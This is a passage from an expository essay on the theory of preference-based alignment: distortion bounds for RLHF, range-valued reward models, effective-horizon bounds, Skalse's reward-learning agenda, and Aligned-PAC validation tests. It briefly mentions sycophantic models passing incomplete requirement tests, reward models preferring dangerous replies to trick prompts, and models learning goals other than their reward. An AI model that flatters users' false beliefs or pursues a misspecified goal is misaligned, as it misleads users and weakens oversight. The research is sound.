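No algorithm can avoid this using comparisons alone. If the low-income students valued the information at 2 instead of 10, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot should leave it out, yet every rater would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

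They propose a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer. From these ranges a developer can compute $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. One version of the method gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined, although the method had no information about which quality each rater had judged.

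Combining the data made an ordinary reward model worse at rejecting dangerous replies. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving such replies, it gave the dangerous reply the higher score 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness. In one version of the new method, scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced the rate from 32% to 13% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

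A developer can calculate $r^2$ before tuning a language model. A low value is a sign that raters are applying different standards, but it doesn't show what those standards are. A developer also can't use $r^2$ to detect when raters agree on something false, and would need something like the sycophancy bias statistic for that.

How much can the averaging cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost by distortion, the average usefulness of the best possible policy divided by that of the learned one, in the worst case over all populations of users. Each user values answers between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness $s$. At $s = 5$, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each user judges one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

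$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

which is 1.08 at $s = 1$, 2.5 at $s = 5$ and 5.0 at $s = 10$.

The following population nearly reaches this limit. At $s = 5$, let 19.9% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the first group almost always picks it and the second group picks it 38% of the time. Every answer therefore wins half of its comparisons, even though the special answer has an average value of 0.199 and the others 0.080, a ratio of 2.5. A method that sees only these comparisons has to guess, and if there are many answers, it will almost never pick the special one.

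RLHF can do much worse than this limit when the comparisons come from a different distribution than the reference model's answers. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, and the table adds numbers to it.

| Answer | Value to 97% of users | Value to 3% of users | Average value | Chance of beating $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| $B$ | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
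| $C$ | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve $C$, but the reference model almost never gives $C$ and the limit on drift prevents training from changing that. The trained model then gives $B$ rather than $A$ because $B$ does slightly better against $C$, even though users would pick $A$ over $B$ 71% of the time. The loss is a factor of 6.5 at $s = 5$. At $s = 10$, it is a factor of 500 in a similar example with a much smaller minority, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can grow exponentially.

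They also prove that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves the best possible distortion. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the same limit on drift would beat on average, and it does not fit a reward.

These theorems imply that training will undervalue answers that a few people care about strongly, but they don't establish how far real users resemble the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) began to address this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, then used held-out ratings to measure how satisfied each group was. For the worst-off group, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28. Their own method, which can serve different answers to different groups, reduced it to 1.08.

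The guarantee behind that method is far weaker than the measured result. One example has a single prompt with four answers, 50,000 users, ten groups, a sharpness of 5 and 95% confidence. If the best answer is worth 0.8 to a group that makes up a tenth of the users, the theorem of Brodkey and colleagues guarantees that group only about 0.03.

The limit proved by Gölz and colleagues holds for every method only if each user judges a single pair. When the same user judges several pairs, the pattern of choices may reveal that a minority feels strongly. Developers should therefore record which comparisons came from the same user.

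### Bounds set against measured results

In other parts of reinforcement learning, theorists have checked which bounds match practice. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, collected 155 environments in which the same action in the same state always has the same result: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen benchmark and 33 small grid worlds. They used a program to list every state of each environment, sometimes tens of millions, so they could calculate each bound exactly. They then trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, and compared the number of steps each algorithm needed with the number given by each bound.

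Their own measure, the effective horizon, comes from a simple algorithm. At each step, it tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions, plays out the rest of the game $m$ times with random moves after each sequence, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average score. With $A$ possible actions, the effective horizon is $H = k + \log_A m$, for the values of $k$ and $m$ that make $H$ smallest. In a game of $T$ steps, the algorithm needs $T^2A^H$ steps of experience. In the first 50 steps of the game Freeway, with three actions, $H$ is at most 10.2, which gives about 180 million steps. The worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$ steps, while PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million.

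| Bound | Rank correlation with PPO's results | Typical factor by which it was wrong | Correct predictions of whether PPO would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 6 million | 72% |
| Planning ahead only as far as necessary | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Deliberate exploration | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

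PPO found the best policy in 95 of the 155 environments, so always predicting success would have been correct 61% of the time. The worst-case bound barely improved on that. The bound for deliberate exploration was the closest in size but ranked the environments poorly, because PPO and DQN explore at random.

The comparison is not a clean forecast, because Laidlaw and colleagues arrived at the effective horizon after noticing a pattern in the same 155 environments, and they chose each bound's cut-off for predicting success to suit the results. A separate test on 77 versions of the grid worlds with extra rewards was less favourable to the effective horizon. For PPO, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for the effective horizon and 0.20 for the planning bound. For DQN, the planning bound did better, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.35.

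No one can calculate the effective horizon of a language model either, because the calculation requires a complete list of states. The effective horizon also ignores generalization from one situation to similar ones. But theorists of preference training could copy the method by training a few dozen small models against gold reward models. They could calculate coverage, reward variance and other proposed quantities before training, then publish how well each one ranked the runs. None of the preference-training theorems above has been tested against alternatives on that scale.

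### The case for general guarantees

A law that fits past training runs may not hold for a new kind of system. Joar Skalse, who worked on the theorems about hackable rewards and error-regret mismatch, gives this as a reason to develop general theory in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*. Skalse argues that experiments alone cannot give acceptable assurance for very powerful AI, and wants quantitative guarantees that rest on "explicit, auditable assumptions".

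The agenda's first questions are how to express goals, how similar two reward functions must be for one to safely replace the other, and what happens if they are less similar than that. The next are which learning methods converge to a good enough reward, how sensitive they are to wrong assumptions about people, and how to optimize a reward whose error has a known limit. Similarity can't be measured by numerical difference alone. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes all the numbers but no decision, while swapping rewards of 0.001 and 0 changes the numbers very little and reverses the decision.

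Skalse calls the question of what happens when assumptions are wrong crucial, because any method relies on assumptions about ethics and psychology that nobody will get exactly right. Preference theory has also been weakest on this question. A theorem that bounded the damage from raters who depart slightly from the Bradley-Terry model would be more useful than one that proved a faster convergence rate for raters who fit it exactly.

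Skalse thinks a mathematical theory of how to specify goals could be ready in one to three years if more people worked on it. This estimate doesn't count on help from AI that proves theorems. Such AI could speed up the proofs, but researchers would still have to find out whether real raters satisfy the theorems' assumptions. Skalse's agenda leaves out interpretability. It also leaves out the problem of a model learning a different goal from the one its reward expresses, which Skalse says may be the bigger problem.

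Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) abandon the idea of a single true reward in *Alignment via Generalization*. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, extends "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how well success on a sample carries over to new cases. A developer describes the intended behaviour through many requirements, each with its own measure of loss, kind of test case and threshold for acceptable loss. The question is whether a model that meets the requirements used in training also meets new ones from the same source.

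One of their theorems gives a test that a developer could run today. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the model exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of requirements. The developer need only draw 120 new requirements at random, test the model on 35 cases of each, and accept it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. That takes 4,200 cases. This works because 35 cases reveal a violation of that size at least half the time. If more than 5% of requirements had such violations, each draw would have at least a 2.5% chance of exposing one, and the chance of passing all 120 would be below 5%.

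This guarantee contains no unknown constants and holds regardless of how the developer trained the model. But the test can reject good models, because one that is exactly at a threshold will often fail by chance. Measuring how much worse a model does on new requirements than on those used in training also takes more data. The simplest estimator of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua needs about 14,000 new requirements to measure this gap to within 0.05.

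Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that all their guarantees depend on the choice of where the requirements come from. If no requirement involves a user with a false belief, a sycophantic model can pass. If 1% of the requirements do, 120 random draws will miss all of them about 30% of the time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that AI systems might help to propose requirements, but such a system could share the model's blind spots.

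They also prove that a training procedure can satisfy all the training requirements at once. The proof assumes that a single model could meet every requirement by some margin, and that ordinary training finds a nearly optimal model however the developer weights the requirements. With 100 requirements and a margin of 0.1, their formula gives about 24,000 rounds, with a model trained in each. They do not establish when success on the training requirements extends to new ones, which is the question the framework was designed to pose.

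The validation theorem is the more useful of these results because it assumes so little about the model. It detects only failures that somebody has already thought to test for and doesn't predict new ones, so developers still need theories to help identify what to test for.

### How to read a new theorem

A reader with an hour to spend on a new theorem could make these checks before applying the five questions and assigning a grade.

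1. Write down the result in one sentence, without symbols. If it is only that the loss is at most some amount, the theorem is a guarantee and should be judged by its size.
2. Find out whether the true reward is anything more than what the raters' own choices express.
3. Put in numbers from a real training run, including the constants, and compare the result with the largest value that is possible at all.
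4. Change each unknown input by a factor of ten and see whether the conclusion survives.
5. Look for the simplest rival. A formula in $\sqrt{\log M}$ should be compared with one in $\log M$, and a new measure of reward models with plain accuracy.
6. Check whether the researchers fitted any constants to their own experiments.

### A design for a registered forecast

Researchers could go further and publish a theorem's prediction before anyone trains the models. The law of Aouad and colleagues suits this well because the unknown $p$ nearly cancels when we predict a change in drift. The drift at which the data become the limit is $\log(1+2pM)$. With a hundred times as many comparisons, it rises by about 4.6 nats, whatever the value of $p$, as long as $2pM$ is well above 1. The gain they prove achievable stops growing at a drift that rises half as much, by about 2.3 nats. In best-of-$n$ sampling,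 the best $n$ should therefore be between 10 and 100 times as large. The theorem doesn't derive a fall in quality, so the experiment would test the rule that Aouad and colleagues base on the theorem for setting the drift budget.

The researchers would train one reward model on 3,000 human comparisons and another on 300,000 from the same source. Before training, they would publish the predicted range, the values of $n$ they will test and their method for locating the peak. They would also publish a forecast from an engineer who has not seen the theorem, and the simplest forecast, that the best $n$ stays the same. New raters would then compare the selected answers with ordinary samples at each $n$. These raters may share the earlier raters' errors, so the researchers should also check the answers' facts and measure their length and their agreement with users' mistakes.

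The experiment needs the hundredfold difference in data because quality changes slowly near its peak. On the best-of-$n$ curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, a developer who stopped at 1.9 nats when the peak was at 6.4 would lose only a fifth of the gain. If the whole gain is worth 20 points of win rate, the difference is 4 points. With 4,000 judgements at each setting, the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points. If the peak moved by only half as much, the difference would be under 1 point, and the experiment would need far more judgements.

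One success would prove little, so the researchers should register forecasts for perhaps 20 training runs with different models and data. The informative runs are those where the theorem and the simple forecast disagree. If there are eight of these, a theorem with no predictive value has a 3.5% chance of being right on at least seven. The researchers would also have to commit to publishing every result.
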